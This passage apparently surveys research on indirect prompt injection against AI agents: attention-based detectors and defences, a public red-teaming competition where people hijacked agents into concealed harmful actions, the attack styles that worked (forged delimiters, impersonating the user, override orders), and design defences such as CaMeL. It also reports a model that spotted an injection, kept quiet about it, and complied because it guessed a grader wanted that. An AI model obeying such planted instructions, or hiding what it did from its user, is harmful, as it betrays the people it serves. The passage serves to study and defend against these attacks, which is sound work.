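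Translation was the most vulnerable of the four tasks, as the geography worksheet might suggest, since the model has to process every sentence of the outside text closely. BASIS also worked least well on translation, where it rejected 31 percent of the inputs whose injections would have failed, compared with 9 percent for sentiment. When an attacker could see the breach probe's score and adjust to it, the share of attacks that succeeded and got past BASIS rose from 0.6 to 24 percent, though that test had only 50 attacks.

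A defender could also remove the injected passage instead of rejecting the whole input. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) introduces Rennervate, a method that uses attention to do this. On LLaMA2, two strong automated attacks succeeded nearly 95 percent of the time without a defence. After removal, one succeeded in at most 7 percent of cases and the other in none. Rennervate had not been trained on either attack, but the attacks had not been adapted to evade it. Removal would also leave a translation incomplete if the user wanted the whole text translated.

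### Does the shift cause the model to obey?

Attention may shift to an injected command without causing the model to follow it. As with Userness, the wording of the command might affect attention and compliance separately. The shift may also come too late to matter, because a head's queries and keys depend on what earlier layers have computed. If those layers have already selected the injected task, later heads will draw on the command as a result. Hung and colleagues measured the weights without changing them, so their data can't separate these possibilities. They did rule out text length as the explanation. Because the weights add up to 1, any extra text takes some attention from the instruction, but lengthening harmless text lowered the focus score only slightly.

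Testing whether attention causes an effect requires changing the attention while leaving the rest of the computation alone. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes such a test for persuasive text in multiple-choice questions. The researchers copied activations from a run with the persuasive text into a run without it, and recorded how the attention patterns of a few selected heads changed. They then *replayed* the changed patterns in the same run without the copied activations. They also *froze* the patterns by copying the activations again while holding the heads to their original attention patterns. If replaying reproduces the effect on the answer and freezing blocks it, the effect passes through those patterns. The paper reports that the patterns of its "decision heads" carried the effect.

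*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports a shift in the opposite direction. The prompt stated the true topic of a request, and the researchers injected a different topic at a neutral stretch of text that followed. The model took up the injected topic, yet it gave the true one more attention than in runs without the injection (2.0 to 3.4 times as much in one version of the test). The researchers then blocked all attention to the true topic. Without the injection, the model lost the topic every time. With it, the injected topic stayed in place every time, so the attention to the true topic had not been affecting the outcome. The injection acted on a band of the model's layers, so the result may not apply to an ordinary sentence planted in the prompt.

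*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Coarse measures of where attention went did not explain which jailbreaks worked. Nudging the attention of important heads, or halving their output, had weak and inconsistent effects. Completely switching off the best-chosen heads reduced compliance much more, and responses to harmless requests were mostly unaffected.

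On this evidence, particular heads can be part of the cause, but the amount of attention a passage receives is a poor measure of its influence. The distraction effect is a useful warning sign, but it is still unclear whether it plays a causal role, because none of these experiments tested the heads that Attention Tracker selects.

### Steering attention towards an instruction

Researchers had already changed attention weights to help models follow legitimate instructions. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which lets a user mark part of a prompt for emphasis. In selected attention heads, PASTA multiplies the weight of every unmarked token by 0.01, then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. To choose the heads, the researchers steered each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept those that ranked high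 on every task.

Two later methods don't select particular heads. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) proposes SpotLight, which applies to every head but intervenes only where the instruction gets less than a target share of attention, set at 10 percent in the paper. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) presents InstABoost, which adds the same constant B to the instruction's attention scores in every head, before the softmax.

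All three multiply the instruction's weight relative to the rest of the prompt by some factor M. If the instruction's share was ψ, its new share is

$$\psi' = \frac{M\psi}{M\psi + 1 - \psi}$$

The table shows what happens in a head where the instruction starts with 5 percent.

| Method | Heads | Factor M | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | 25 to 86 selected heads in LLaMA-7B | 100 | 84% |
| SpotLight | All heads below the target | 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 | 9.5% |
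| InstABoost, with B = 2 | All heads | e² ≈ 7.4 | 28% |

PASTA changes attention far more in each head, which may explain why Zhang and colleagues found that steering every head worked less well than steering a few.

PASTA's results show both the benefit and the cost. In one test, the model had to name a person's occupation and give the answer in JSON. With PASTA, LLaMA-7B's share of valid JSON rose from 60 to 97 percent, and its share of correct answers in that format rose from 55 to 85 percent. GPT-J, an older open model, produced valid JSON in 92 percent of cases instead of 29, but its share of correct answers fell from 25 to 19 percent. It followed the instruction about format and lost track of the biography. (Putting asterisks around the instruction, as a person might, cut LLaMA-7B's valid JSON to 19 percent. Neither model had been through instruction tuning.)

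SpotLight helped seven models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, follow instructions on IFEval, a test with instructions that a program can check. The share of prompts in which the models followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. In longer conversations, accuracy dropped by 18.2 percent on average over five turns without SpotLight and by 9.3 percent with it. However, an extreme target made the output incoherent.

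Guardieiro and colleagues explain this trade-off with a simplified model of a transformer, in which the instruction and the rest of the prompt supply competing rules. If m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at some step, boosting increases the force that the competing rules need to override the instruction by a factor of about

$$\frac{m e^{B} + k}{m + k}$$

With one instruction rule, nine competing ones and B = 2, the factor is only about 1.6. With five of each, it is about 4.2. Boosting therefore protects an instruction less when a long document adds many competing rules. A larger B protects it more but also weakens other rules needed for the answer, such as the facts in a user's question. Real transformers don't store rules in separate rows as this analysis assumes, though the experiments show the same kind of damage from too much boosting.

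SpotLight and InstABoost take different approaches to avoiding the damage. Venkateswaran and Contractor, who developed SpotLight, criticise fixed adjustments such as PASTA's for increasing attention to an instruction even when it already has enough. Guardieiro and colleagues, who developed InstABoost, reply that a fixed target can leave too little attention for the user's content. They report that InstABoost matched or beat the other methods on 15 tasks, but they ran their main comparison only on Llama-3-8B, so the results don't settle the question for larger models.

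Steering experiments show that attention to an instruction affects whether a model follows it, but they don't show that an injection works by drawing attention away from the original instruction, because forcing a change on many attention heads may have effects that the natural shift does not.

### Heads of Security

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same operation as a defence, but with a separate factor for each head, set by training. The software first labels every token as trusted, untrusted or template. Trusted tokens include the system prompt, the user's message and the model's own output. Tool results are normally untrusted. Template tokens are the role markers and similar formatting.

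Each head then has a *gate* for each source, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its attention to tokens from that source. For an earlier token j with scaled attention score s_j and source c_j, the new weight is

$$\tilde{a}_j = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_j})\, e^{s_j}}{\sum_k \sigma(g_{c_k})\, e^{s_k}}$$

The learned number g sets the gate, and σ keeps it between 0 and 1. In practice the software adds log σ(g) to the score inside the softmax, which comes to the same thing. Suppose a head would give equal weight to a trusted instruction and an untrusted command. With a gate of 1 on the trusted text and 0.1 on the untrusted text, the trusted share is

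$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 0.91$$

With a gate of 0.01 on the untrusted text, the trusted text gets 1 / 1.01, or about 99 percent, of the head's attention. The gate in another head may stay open, so the model can still read the web page it has to summarise.

Each gate also depends on the source of the token at the current position, so three sources give nine gates per head. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, which makes 46,080 gates, and training changes only these numbers. A newer version of SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer answers that ignore an injection, changes 349 million numbers. Shilov and colleagues used SecAlign's training pairs for both methods, so the comparison mainly reflects what each method trains.

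The defences were tested on InjecAgent, a set of simulated tasks in which an attacker wants an agent to use a particular tool. Other language models wrote the attacks after training against one of the targets. The table gives the highest success rate any of these trained attackers reached.

| Model | Undefended | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

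InjecAgent's original fixed attacks never succeeded against the undefended gpt-oss-20b in the same setting, so they would have given no hint of its weakness.

An attacker could probably do better than the 10 percent. That figure came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. The one trained against the gates themselves reached only 3 percent, and Shilov and colleagues suggest that it succeeded too rarely in training to learn much. A training method that avoids this problem might produce a stronger attack.

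An attacker with full access to the model's internals did much better. Shilov and colleagues designed such an attack specifically against the gates and measured the computation it needed to succeed in half of the test cases. On AgentDojo, another set of agent tasks, it needed about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations against the gates and 2.2 to 2.3 × 10¹⁶ against the undefended model or SecAlign. On InjecAgent, the required computation also rose roughly threefold. The gates therefore make the attack require more computation but don't prevent it. Full access is realistic for open models, which anyone can download.

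### How useful the defended models remain

A defence that damages ordinary answers has little practical value, and the gates compare well with other defences in this respect. The next table gives gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on prompts that contain only trusted text. ASIDE is an earlier defence that changes how the model represents data. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

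| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | ASIDE | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, no worked examples | 72.0% | 71.6% | 71.7% | 72.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, five examples | 68.3% | 59.4% | 52.1% | 67.2% |
| MMLU, five examples | 82.3% | 54.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| GSM8K, one example | 93.6% | 70.9% | 93.2% | 92.3% |

SecAlign's losses were even larger on Llama-3.3-70B, where accuracy on GSM8K with one example fell from 93.7 to 2.0 percent. The model often answered the example instead of the question after it. Its training prompts had contained one instruction followed by data, and it seems to have learned to treat later questions as data even when they came from the user. In three-turn conversations, it also sometimes carried on with an earlier request. Shilov and colleagues argue that the gates avoided this problem because they leave training so little to change, and that more varied training data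 might also fix it in SecAlign.

The gates mostly worked well with agents. On AgentDojo, they cut the success rate of fixed attacks on Llama-3.3-70B from 23.1 to 0.9 percent, and the model completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks than without them. On AgentDyn, which sets tasks in changing environments, the attack success rate fell from 18.5 to 1.4 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 33.7 to 18.3 percent. SecAlign instead raised that share from 33.7 to 41.7 percent, though 5.4 percent of attacks succeeded. A developer whose agents do work like AgentDyn's might reasonably prefer SecAlign.

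Training the heads separately also worked better than suppressing untrusted text equally in all of them. When Shilov and colleagues applied equal suppression to gpt-oss-20b, a moderate setting kept the model useful on AgentDojo but let 11.1 percent of attacks succeed. A stronger setting cut this to 1.5 percent, and the model completed 50.8 percent of tasks under attack. With the learned gates, 1.1 percent of attacks succeeded and the model completed 59.6 percent of tasks.

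### What the gates change inside the model

In both models, most heads learned to shift attention away from untrusted text, but a minority learned to shift attention towards it. Shilov and colleagues suspected that this minority helps the model recognise injections. They tested this on gpt-oss-20b by switching off the gates in one group of heads or the other. The model had to summarise emails and point out any injected instructions to send a message.

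| Active gates | Model sent the message | Model reported the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only in heads that shift towards trusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only in heads that shift towards untrusted text | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The reporting rates support their suspicion. They also show a drawback of the full defence, which made the model less than a third as likely to warn the user as it was with no defence.

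The rates of sending the message fit less well with the idea that attention to a command causes obedience. Gates that increased attention to untrusted text lowered the rate as much as gates that reduced that attention. Perhaps a model that recognises an injection is less likely to follow it. But all the rates are below 1 percent, so it is hard to compare the groups with this test.

Shilov and colleagues also trained role probes like those of Ye and colleagues. In AgentDojo, the undefended gpt-oss-20b often failed to represent tool results as tool text. With the gates, the probe readings for tool results were much more accurate across the layers, and injected commands scored lower on Userness.

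This agrees with the theory of role confusion, but the gates partly guarantee the improvement. The software labels the untrusted tokens, and every gated head treats those tokens differently, so the hidden states contain a new trace of the label that a probe can detect. The lower Userness is more informative because it suggests that the label also counteracts the effect of user-like style. But the gates changed attention and role readings together, so the experiment can't show which change made the model safer.

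### ASIDE: marking data by rotation

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) acts once, at the start, whereas the gates act wherever a head draws on earlier text. A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that normally depends only on the token, so the word "send" gets the same embedding in a user's request and in a planted command. *ASIDE* rotates the embedding by 90 degrees if the token belongs to the data. It splits the list into pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). For instance, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length but points in a perpendicular direction.

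The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters. The model learns what it means through ordinary instruction tuning, with no examples of attacks. The tokens of a planted sentence are rotated even if the sentence imitates a user's style perfectly.

Zverev and colleagues measured how well models keep instructions and data apart by placing an unrelated command either among the instructions, where the model should carry it out, or in the data, where it should not. ASIDE improved this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over models with the standard architecture, which used delimiters and an explanatory prompt instead. It also lowered the average success rate of injections on four tests.

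| Test | Standard model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, programming tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks of familiar form | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attacks of unfamiliar form | 45% | 36% |

More than a quarter of the StruQ attacks still worked, so the rotation makes the two kinds of text easier to separate but doesn't guarantee that the model treats them differently. Wu and colleagues' earlier method, which adds a learned embedding for each level instead of rotating the data, did little better than the standard models in these tests.

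ASIDE did badly in Shilov's comparison on agent tasks. The defended gpt-oss-20b mostly lost the ability to call tools, and completed about 10 percent of tasks on AgentDojo and almost none on the other three test sets. This may be because ASIDE retrains the whole model, and the training data contained only short, single-turn exchanges. The original paper tested ASIDE on single-turn tasks, where the models kept most of their usefulness. The training data is a more likely explanation than poor implementation by a rival team, since Kortukov, Panfilov and Samek worked on both papers and the team tried several ways of adapting ASIDE to the model.

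### Labels that come from outside

Attention Tracker, BASIS, ASIDE and the gates all need someone to label tokens as instructions or data. An email program can do this easily, because it knows which text came from the mail server. Zverev and colleagues leave aside general chatbots, where a user may paste a stranger's document into the same message as the request. If the software labels that whole message as trusted, neither rotation nor gates will restrain instructions in the document.

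Gates also require standard attention, which gives each earlier token a separate weight. Some newer architectures use linear attention, which has no such weights, so they would need a different mechanism.

A harder problem arises when the user wants the model to follow instructions in outside text. Shilov and colleagues give the example of installing a software package, where the agent may have to carry out steps from the package's documentation. They therefore present the gates as one part of a larger defence, because something else has to decide what the user has authorised. If the teacher wants the model to answer the questions on her geography worksheet, labelling the file untrusted may stop the model from naming the rivers, but labelling it trusted would extend that trust to any command hidden in the file.

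## The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena: testing agents against human attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition in which hundreds of people tried to hijack AI agents. By contrast, language models wrote most of the attacks on the attention gates.

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, ran the competition on its website over three weeks and published the results in March 2026. Anthropic proposed the competition, and OpenAI, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advised on the scenarios, the scoring or the paper. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking agents that ran on 13 models. Gray Swan hid the models' names so that nobody could single out a particular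 company.

### Attacks the user should not notice

Each scenario starts partway through a conversation. In one, a user has asked an email assistant whether anything is urgent, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In another, a shopper asks for a five-star review of a product. The attacker controls the comment field of an existing review and wants the agent to post one star but tell the shopper it posted five.

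In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if it produced the harmful action and the agent's final message didn't give it away. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the message on criteria such as whether it concealed the injection. Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model, so Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, simplifies slightly in writing that an attack had to meet both conditions.

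The attackers had several advantages. They saw the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers asked the developers to switch off any separate filters, and most of the models ran without their reasoning mode. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That is reasonable given what the attackers knew, but the rates average over everyone's failed drafts, and a skilled attacker would do better than the average participant.

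After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts in the competition, which the paper's abstract rounds to 272,000. The paper's introduction gives the total as more than 240,000, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives it as more than 250,000. Both are consistent with the exact count, though the paper doesn't explain the 240,000 figure, which may come from an earlier count.

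Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. An attempt is one attack on one model, whether or not the participant submitted it for judging. Participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts, and an attack they didn't submit counts as a failure even if it worked.

### Results by model and setting

Every model was vulnerable to some attacks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 8.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the least, at 0.5 percent. The rates were 1.0 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and 4.8 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2. These figures cover the 37 scenarios in the two main rounds and exclude the four in a pilot round. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13.

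One of the models tested was an open 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained with SecAlign. The researchers later collected up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario, including 217 against this model and 44 against Opus 4.5. SecAlign's preference training evidently didn't protect the model well against human attackers.

Attacks succeeded in 4.8 percent of attempts on agents with tools such as email and shopping, 3.1 percent on agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.5 percent on programming agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially vulnerable when operating a screen, where 16.2 percent of attacks worked. Dziemian and colleagues built the programming scenarios from transcripts of real coding sessions, and they suggest that these may have resembled the models' safety training more closely, which could explain the lower rate.

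The headline rates exclude attacks in which the agent took the harmful action but then revealed it to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7 percent of attacks that produced the harmful action also kept it out of the final message, so its official rate of 0.5 percent implies that the agent took the harmful action in roughly 2 percent of attempts. A user who reads that the agent has deleted a file may be able to limit the damage, but the disclosure doesn't restore the file.

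More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on a test of doctoral-level science questions was −0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Larger Claude models resisted attacks better than smaller ones. The developer mattered more than the science score. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score around 85 percent on the test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

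### Which kinds of attack worked

The researchers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 kinds, with about four labels per attempt. The table shows some of them.

| Kind of attack | Success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Forged reasoning | 4.3% | 13,878 |
| Forged markers or delimiters | 4.0% | 56,603 |
| Invented messages from the user or assistant | 3.7% | 56,909 |
| A justification for the action | 3.5% | 138,511 |
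| Posing as the user or an authority | 3.4% | 111,270 |
| An open order to override the rules | 3.4% | 50,086 |
| A claim of urgency | 3.3% | 64,244 |
| An appeal to emotion | 1.6% | 1,152 |

The top three all imitate text from a different source, as the theory of role confusion would predict. But the differences are small, and because most attempts combine several kinds, the table can't show which kind made an attempt succeed.

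Forged reasoning also did far worse here than in the agent experiment by Ye and colleagues, where it worked more than half the time. Ye's team carefully imitated the style of particular models, while the Arena's label covers any attempt to forge reasoning, however crude. The Arena also required concealment and used mostly different models.

One participant wrote 63 nearly identical versions of a successful template that presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Because the models came from several developers, Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of a weakness in how models learn to follow instructions. It also shows how much a competition's results can depend on one inventive person. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of all activity.

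### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 2.5 percent worked against Opus 4.5, 45 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53 percent against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. These rates are higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once.

An earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, shows the same effect more clearly. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and a little over 3 percent succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from this data, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time against all the agents they tested.

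Attacks transferred much better from robust models to less robust ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which attacks differ in strength and models differ in resistance. Only the strongest attacks would then break Opus 4.5, and most of those would also break the other models.

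Either way, an attacker has a reason to develop an attack on the most robust model available and then try it on others. Dziemian concludes that somebody who cracks that model will likely crack everything. This overstates what any single attack can do, since each still failed more than half the time on some models, but somebody with several such attacks would have a good chance.

### What half a percent means

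At a success rate of 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{100} \approx 0.39$$

or about 39 percent. After 139 attempts it would pass 50 percent. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5 percent, eight attempts would be enough for an even chance.

Attempts are not really independent, though, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Participants never broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios. If they spread their attempts evenly and those 24 scenarios are truly safe, the success rate in the other 13 must be about 1.4 percent, which gives a 76 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. For an attacker limited to one randomly chosen scenario, the chance drops to about 27 percent, because repeated attempts never succeed in the safe ones.

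An attacker can see which drafts came close, revise them, and reuse any that work. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The average success rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger from someone who already has a good attack. Successful attacks also accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

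Dziemian argues that 0.5 percent is serious because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the rate applies only to attacks, and most emails and web pages are not attacks. If an agent reads 2,000 items a day and one in a thousand contains an attack as effective as the average Arena attempt, it receives two attacks a day, and one succeeds about every 100 days. That may still be too often for an agent that handles payments. The searches of the public web found mostly crude instructions, so successful attacks on an ordinary user's agent are probably much rarer at present.

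### Requests that fit the user's task

The harmful actions in the Arena were close to the agent's existing task, and the agent could usually finish that task too. In a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, Dave Fisher reported a solo test of how much this matters. He planted requests in tool results and ran each version six times on 16 large models.

When the planted text asked for a harmless code phrase somewhere in the answer, the models complied in 85 of 96 trials (88.5 percent). When it asked them to drop the user's question and reply with only the phrase, they complied in 33 of 96 (34.4 percent). A more aggressive wording of the second request worked in 38.5 percent of trials, so tone made little difference. Gemma 4 31B added the phrase every time but never dropped the user's question.

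Fisher concludes that models resist a planted request mainly when following it means visibly dropping the user's task. This is plausible and agrees with the finding in *IH-Benchmark* that small changes to an answer are harder to prevent than conspicuous actions. But the two requests also differed in how they were presented. The one compatible with the user's task was written as a note from the system, while the other was openly labelled as a new instruction, which models may recognise from their training.

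His second experiment suggests that this difference matters. The agent could issue refunds, and every version of the planted text contained the same request for $500. The supposed system note worked in 24 of 48 trials, an explicit override of the refund policy in 9, and a polite aside in only 1. The harm to the user's task was the same each time, so something else in the wording must have made the difference.

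Fisher ran this study alone, with few trials per model, and had to correct four errors in its scoring and design. The 88.5 percent is also not comparable with the Arena's rates, because adding a meaningless phrase is harmless, so a model has little reason to refuse. Fisher found that some models treated the phrase as a sign of a test. Qwen 3.5 identified the injection in its written reasoning in 62 of 86 trials but never mentioned it to the user. It sometimes complied because it guessed that the grader wanted it to.

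### Developers' own figures

Most new models come with a system card, in which the developer describes the model's abilities and safety tests. VentureBeat, a technology news site, used documents from 2026 to compare how four companies tested for prompt injection.

| Developer and model | Published injection tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Attacks from a Gray Swan contest, an automated attacker called Shade, and 129 browser environments |
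| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Known attacks through connectors to outside services |
| Google, Gemini 3 models | None |
| Meta, Llama models | The 97 tasks of AgentDojo |

Percentages from different rows aren't directly comparable. According to VentureBeat's headline, attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31 percent of the time before safeguards engaged. That figure depends on both how hard the testers tried and how weak the model was.

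A later article on a small news site, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), states that OpenAI reported 99.99 percent robustness for GPT-6 Sol against direct injection and 97.13 percent against indirect injection. If these are shares of attacks resisted, the failure rate is hundreds of times higher for planted text than for text the user types. The second figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads web pages, but it is hard to interpret unless OpenAI also explains whether the attacks adapted to the model.

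*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how a measured attack success rate can rise when someone attacks the product in earnest. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has a mode that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. A firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this product and got success rates of roughly 60 to 80 percent on a small sample.

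The first result may have been right. If the 720 trials were independent, zero successes would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that the true success rate was below about 3/720, or 0.4 percent. But the ten runs of each scenario are closely related, and if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit rises to about 4 percent. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, and Rehberger's was of a different kind.

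*AutoDojo* (2026) found a similar but smaller gap by generating new attacks automatically. On simulated GitHub and shopping tasks, the detector PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks but let through 7 to 13 percent of the generated ones. Even when nobody was attacking, PIGuard cut the share of GitHub tasks that GPT-4o mini completed from 65 to 30 percent.

Gray Swan has since begun publishing results from its own tests of newer models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, injection attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attempts were independent, these results would correspond to success rates of about 0.15 and 17 percent per attempt.

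The contests have also grown. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for the new series. In a November 2026 contest listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron. This range looks similar to that of the first Arena, but Gray Swan's contests also collect jailbreaks, so the two don't form a trend.

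### Whether training can solve the problem

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers language models "inherently confusable". He doubts that developers can ever fully prevent prompt injection and would use ordinary software to limit the damage.

OpenAI puts more hope in training. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, to attack its other models. In IH-Challenge, by contrast, only the defending model learned from the contest. OpenAI writes that GPT-Red "scales our ability to find vulnerabilities so we can fix them before wider deployment". It also writes that "commonly used robustness evaluations have already been saturated by our latest models", which is an argument for stronger attackers but doesn't mean the problem is solved.

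Anthropic's position is less clear. It proposed the Arena, and three of its researchers co-wrote the resulting paper, as did three from OpenAI. The paper calls for "system-level and architectural defenses beyond model-level robustness training alone". Co-writing a research paper doesn't set company policy, but it suggests that people at both companies consider training necessary but insufficient.

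Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, including some that had reported an attack success rate of zero. This supports David C, since a developer can never test every possible wording. But training has clearly helped. Of the collected Arena attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 4 Argon had the best result in Gray Swan's later injection test.

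Much of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. Lowering the attack success rate helps if attacks are rare or mistakes are easy to undo, but it is not enough if one successful attack can empty a bank account, because no measured rate guarantees that a newly worded attack will fail.

### CaMeL: keeping the plan away from the data

A design can offer a limited guarantee if it doesn't depend on the model recognising an injection. Dziemian and colleagues point to CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL takes the agent's plan only from the user's request and labels data to limit what the agent may do with it.

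It divides the work between two models. The first sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes the plan as a short program. The second reads the outside text and answers questions about it, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and passes values from one step to the next. For the Arena's request about urgent email, the plan might look like this:

```python
inbox = get_unread_emails()
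urgent = [e for e in inbox if ask(e, "Is this urgent?") == "yes"]
show_user(summarise(urgent))
```

The planning model writes these lines before the marketing email is opened. The email may contain an order to mark the contract message as read, and the reading model may even treat the order as genuine, but the program has no step that marks anything as read, and the reading model can't add one.

An attacker can still exploit a fixed plan by changing a value within it. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a contract to the address in a supplier's latest email. An attacker who controls that email can supply his own address. CaMeL's labels are meant to catch this by recording where each value came from and who may see it. They stay attached when the program combines or copies values. Before sending the contract, the software checks the labels, which show that the document is confidential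 and that the address came from an outside email. Depending on the rules, it can then refuse or ask the user to confirm.

Role tags and attention gates also use labels, but the model has to learn to follow them. In CaMeL, the check is a line of conventional code, which no wording in an email can override. This is close to the parameterised query that Willison hoped for in 2022, except that the language model still reads the data and can still misinterpret it.

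The protection requires a planning step for each request and often several calls to the reading model, so it takes more time and computation than a single agent. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the rules are too loose, data can leak. If they are too strict, the agent interrupts users so often that they may start approving everything without looking.

Some tasks also can't be fully planned in advance. When an agent installs software by following its documentation, the planning model can't read the text that determines the next step. The developer can either have the agent refuse such tasks or let the documentation influence the plan, which again lets an attacker steer the agent through that text.

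CaMeL also does not ensure that an answer is true. In the email program above, text in the marketing email can cause the reading model to label that email urgent, and the program then summarises it together with the contract message. At that step, the reading model may follow an instruction in the marketing email to leave the contract out. The agent will not have marked anything as read, but the user may still miss the deadline.
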